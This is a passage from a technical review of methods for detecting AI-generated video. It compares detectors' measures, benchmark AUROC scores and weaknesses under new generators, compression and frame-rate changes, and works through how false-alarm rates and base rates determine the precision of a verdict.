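*Latent Advection Deficit*, from November 2026, adapts the idea of warping error. It encodes each frame with the autoencoder of an open video generator, uses optical flow to warp the encoded frame $z_t$ onto the next one, and calculates the share of the total change that remains:

$$R = \frac{\sum_t \lVert z_{t+1} - \text{warp}(z_t)\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert z_{t+1} - z_t\rVert^2}$$

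The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. In 50 recorded clips, $R$ averaged 0.43, so optical flow left much of the change unexplained even in real video. Swapping two neighbouring frames raised the average to 0.71. Playing the clips backwards left it at 0.43, so the measure can't detect reversed footage.

On 967 clips, $R$ alone separated generated from recorded video with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding three statistics on how motion varied raised it to 0.83. The combined detector did worse when little moved, with an AUROC of 0.70 on clips with less than 1.6 pixels of motion per frame and 0.89 on clips with more than 4. It scored 0.56, close to chance, on recorded videos in which software had altered only the faces.

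### Too much change or too little

These detectors seem to contradict each other. D3 and ATSS look for clips that change too little or too evenly, while ReStraV and *Latent Advection Deficit* look for too many turns or too much unexplained change. There are other detectors in both groups.

In *Training-free Detection of Text-to-video Generations via Over-coherence*, Brokman, Rachmil and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of each pair of adjacent frames. If the highest similarity is above a threshold of at least 0.99, it becomes the score. Otherwise the score is the lowest similarity. A high score suggests the video is AI-generated, either because a few frames are nearly identical or because the whole clip barely changes. The researchers think generators make neighbouring frames too similar because their designs and training push those frames to match. A real recording with a frame duplicated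 by frame-rate conversion would also score 1, so this detector needs a check for such conversion.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (*MTOR*, October 2026) reported that generated videos were more regular than real ones in three ways. The average embeddings of neighbouring frames were more similar, individual patches matched more closely from one frame to the next, and each frame's similarity to the rest of the clip varied less. A classifier that used only these signs averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over five benchmarks.

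In *Grab-3D*, Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers (2025) studied vanishing points, where parallel lines such as the edges of a corridor appear to meet. As a camera moves through a still scene, these points move smoothly in recorded video but jitter in generated video.

| Detector | What it measures | Generated video, compared with recorded |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | Unevenness of step lengths | Less |
| Over-coherence | Similarity of adjacent frames | More |
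| ATSS | Similarity of all pairs of frames | More |
| MTOR | Similarity and steadiness of frames and patches | More |
| ReStraV | Turns in the path | More |
| *Latent Advection Deficit* | Share of change that motion doesn't explain | More |
| Grab-3D | Jitter of vanishing points | More |

Both sides can be right because one measures total change and the other measures the share of change that motion fails to explain. For example, a recorded clip might have a total change of 2.0, of which motion fails to explain 0.8, while a generated clip has a total change of 1.0, of which motion fails to explain 0.6. The generated clip changes less, but its unexplained share is 60%, compared with 40% in the recording. The recording could be a handheld shot of a street, with a shaking camera and people crossing the picture. The generated clip could show a street with smooth camera movement and a jacket that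 slowly changes shape.

The size of the region and the length of time measured also matter. A jittering corner can leave a whole-frame embedding almost unchanged. MTOR found extra regularity in small patches too, so generated video isn't simply smooth overall and irregular in detail. But MTOR's patch measures average over the frame and the clip, so a few irregular patches in a few frames would barely affect them. A brief irregularity can affect STALL more, because its temporal score depends on a single step.

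In *Latent Advection Deficit*, the AUROC fell to 0.38 when the detector computed $R$ from raw pixels instead of encoded frames. An AUROC below 0.5 means that recorded clips tended to have a larger unexplained share than generated ones. Sensor noise and changes in lighting may explain the reversal, since optical flow can't predict either.

The direction of the difference also varies between generators. When Ben Hayun and colleagues tested D3 on clips from Text2Video-Zero, its AUROC was 0.15, so these clips fluctuated more than the recordings did. On clips from Pika, D3's AUROC was 0.83. Mai and colleagues left Text2Video-Zero out of their dataset because its frames are incoherent.

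The choice of recorded clips used for comparison could explain some of the regularity. Wang and colleagues found that captions alone identified generated clips in GenVideo with an AUROC of 0.93. Captions don't measure how pixels move, so the generated and recorded clips must differ in subject or style. If the recordings show busier scenes than the generated clips, they will look less regular.

A fair test would use pairs of recorded and generated clips that show the same scene and match in length, frame rate, resolution and compression, like those Li and colleagues collected for Skyra. Researchers could compute every measure in the table on each pair, for whole frames and single objects, at gaps from one frame to several seconds. They could then stabilize and denoise the recordings, and add camera shake and noise to the generated clips. If a stabilized recording scores like a generated clip,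 D3 and MTOR have partly been detecting handheld cameras. If the generated clips still have more unexplained change after both treatments, the difference is more likely to come from the generator.

### Generators the detector hasn't seen

Detectors that learn from generated examples often fail on new generators. Brokman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on output from a set of generators, adding generators in order of release. Its accuracy was usually above 90% on the generators in its training set but fell to between roughly 50% and 80% on those released later. Adding more generators didn't reliably close the gap.

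Detectors that need no generated examples avoid this particular problem, but they have also done badly in tests by other researchers. In November 2026, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VICA*, compared 12 existing detectors with their own. VICA hides parts of a video, has a version of V-JEPA predict them from the rest, and looks for differences between the prediction and the actual content. Lin and colleagues trained it on recorded videos, clips from the generator Open-Sora, and recordings in which AI had edited a region. They also trained ReStraV on the Open-Sora data, while D3 and STALL don't use generated examples. These are the AUROC scores, in percent:

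| Test clips | D3 | ReStraV | STALL | VICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 open generators | 64.9 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| 11 closed generators | 71.5 | 40.8 | 77.2 | 90.1 |
| GenVidBench | 81.9 | 91.5 | 42.1 | 92.7 |
| VideoFeedback | 65.1 | 48.6 | 16.8 | 90.7 |
| Magic Videos | 67.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 83.6 |
| GVF | 78.5 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 87.0 |

ReStraV did almost as well as VICA on GenVidBench but was no better than chance on most of the others. STALL's 16.8 on VideoFeedback is odd, because Ben Hayun and colleagues reported scores from 78 to 93 for nine generators in the same collection. A reversed sign in the code would explain a score that low, but then STALL's correct score on the closed generators would be 22.8. Differences in the recorded clips or in how the two teams prepared the frames seem more likely. VICA has the best scores in the table, but its developers ran the test.

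Mai and colleagues tested D3 and ReStraV on videos from newer generators. D3 flagged every clip from Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, but it also flagged nearly every real recording, so its accuracy was 51% on each generator. ReStraV, which they retrained on their own data, reached 68% on Veo 3 and 64% on Sora 2. Their own detector, EA-Swin, learns from the full sequence of embeddings instead of a few statistics, and its accuracy was above 98% on both.

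EA-Swin was 97.4% accurate on 15 groups of clips from generators outside its training data, but it would probably be less accurate on an unfamiliar feed. Mai and colleagues split one pool of recorded videos between training and testing, so only the generators were new. One of the 15 groups also contains clips whose makers didn't name the generator, and some of these may come from Veo 3, which was in the training data.

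The variety of training data makes a large difference. When Mai and colleagues trained DeMamba, an earlier detector, on ten generators, it reached 92% accuracy on new generators. When Lin and colleagues trained it only on Open-Sora, its AUROC ranged from 26 to 72 across six tests. The test clips also differed, so the training data may not account for the whole gap.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues warn in their September 2026 review, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, that rankings of video detectors aren't stable. In one large benchmark, the video network I3D had an AUROC of 89.1% on videos made from still images, against 75.5% for another network, TimeSformer. On closed generators the order reversed, and I3D had 61.2% against TimeSformer's 86.5%. Jia and colleagues recommend judging a detector by its weakest relevant result as well as its average. VICA's weakest result in the table is 83.6,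 D3's is 64.9, ReStraV's is 40.8 and STALL's is 16.8.

There is little evidence on the latest generators. *Latent Advection Deficit* tested its combined detector on 332 clips, half of them from NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano, and got an AUROC of 0.79. The benchmarks in the table predate Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni and MAGI-2, so their scores don't show how well the detectors would work on clips from those models.

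### After compression and re-recording

Ordinary re-encoding seems to reduce detection accuracy only slightly. In *Latent Advection Deficit*, re-encoding 385 clips at half the original quality setting lowered the combined detector's AUROC only from 0.855 to 0.842, though only 32 of those clips were generated. Heavy compression lowered the share of generated clips that EA-Swin detected from 96.5% to 93.8%, and adding noise lowered it to 84.1%.

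Changing the frame rate does much more harm. The AUROC of the motion-compensated measure fell to 0.58 at 15 frames per second and to chance at 10. A platform that halves the frame rate could therefore disable the detector without visibly damaging the video. Brokman and colleagues warn that going below eight frames per second weakens the signal from brief freezes.

Recapturing a video, for example by filming a screen, can weaken detection even more. In a test cited by Jia and colleagues, several established image detectors caught between 0.1% and 46.3% of generated still images after re-digitization. Filming a generated video from a screen would also add camera noise and shake, the kinds of irregular change that D3 and MTOR treat as signs of a real recording, so both could misclassify the clip as real.

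Re-encoding can cause false alarms and missed generated clips, because compression smooths away noise and a conversion can repeat frames. A test should therefore process recorded and generated clips in the same way. If only the generated clips have passed through a social media platform, the detector may learn to recognize the platform's compression.

### From a score to a verdict

Recall the detector that catches 90% of generated clips, wrongly flags 5% of recorded ones, and is right in only about 15% of its alarms when one clip in a hundred is generated. In a feed of 10,000 clips, it flags 90 generated clips and 495 recorded ones, or 585 in all. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clips that are generated, the precision is

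$$\frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

where sensitivity is another name for recall. The table gives the precision for a sensitivity of 90%:

| False-alarm rate | 1% of clips generated | 10% generated | 50% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3% | 28% | 78% |
| 5% | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

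The 26% in the first row is the false-positive rate that *Latent Advection Deficit* measured for its combined detector, with the threshold set to catch 90% of generated clips. The detector's AUROC on those clips was 0.855, but at that threshold, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be wrong on a feed where 1% of clips are generated. *Latent Advection Deficit* warns against using the score alone to accuse anyone of fabricating a video.

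The false-alarm rate should be measured on recordings like those in the feed, including phone footage, screen recordings, edited compilations and games. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 recorded clips with no false alarms. A newsroom that checks only clips someone has already questioned is closer to the right-hand columns and can accept a higher false-alarm rate.

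Passing the detector also doesn't prove that a clip is real. In the feed of 10,000, only 10 of the 9,415 clips that pass are generated, mostly because generated clips are rare in that feed. If half the clips were generated, about one in ten of those that passed would be. Jia and colleagues point out that failing to find evidence of manipulation isn't evidence that a clip is authentic.

As with two trackers, requiring two detectors to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors, each with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, were independent, 77% of their joint alarms in the feed would be correct. But D3, ReStraV and STALL all work from whole-frame embeddings, so the same unusual recording could trigger false alarms in more than one of them. Other kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. For example, a detected watermark such as SynthID can link a clip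 to the service that made it, though a missing watermark is inconclusive because other services don't add that mark.

Visible faults can serve as the second kind of evidence. Suppose people inspect the 585 flagged clips and, as in the first example, confirm a fault in 60% of the generated ones and 1% of the recorded ones. They would confirm faults in 54 generated clips and about 5 recorded ones, so if they judged all of these clips to be AI-generated, they would be right about 92% of the time. Of the other 526 flagged clips, about 36 would be generated. With no other evidence, the verdict on each of them should be "cannot tell".
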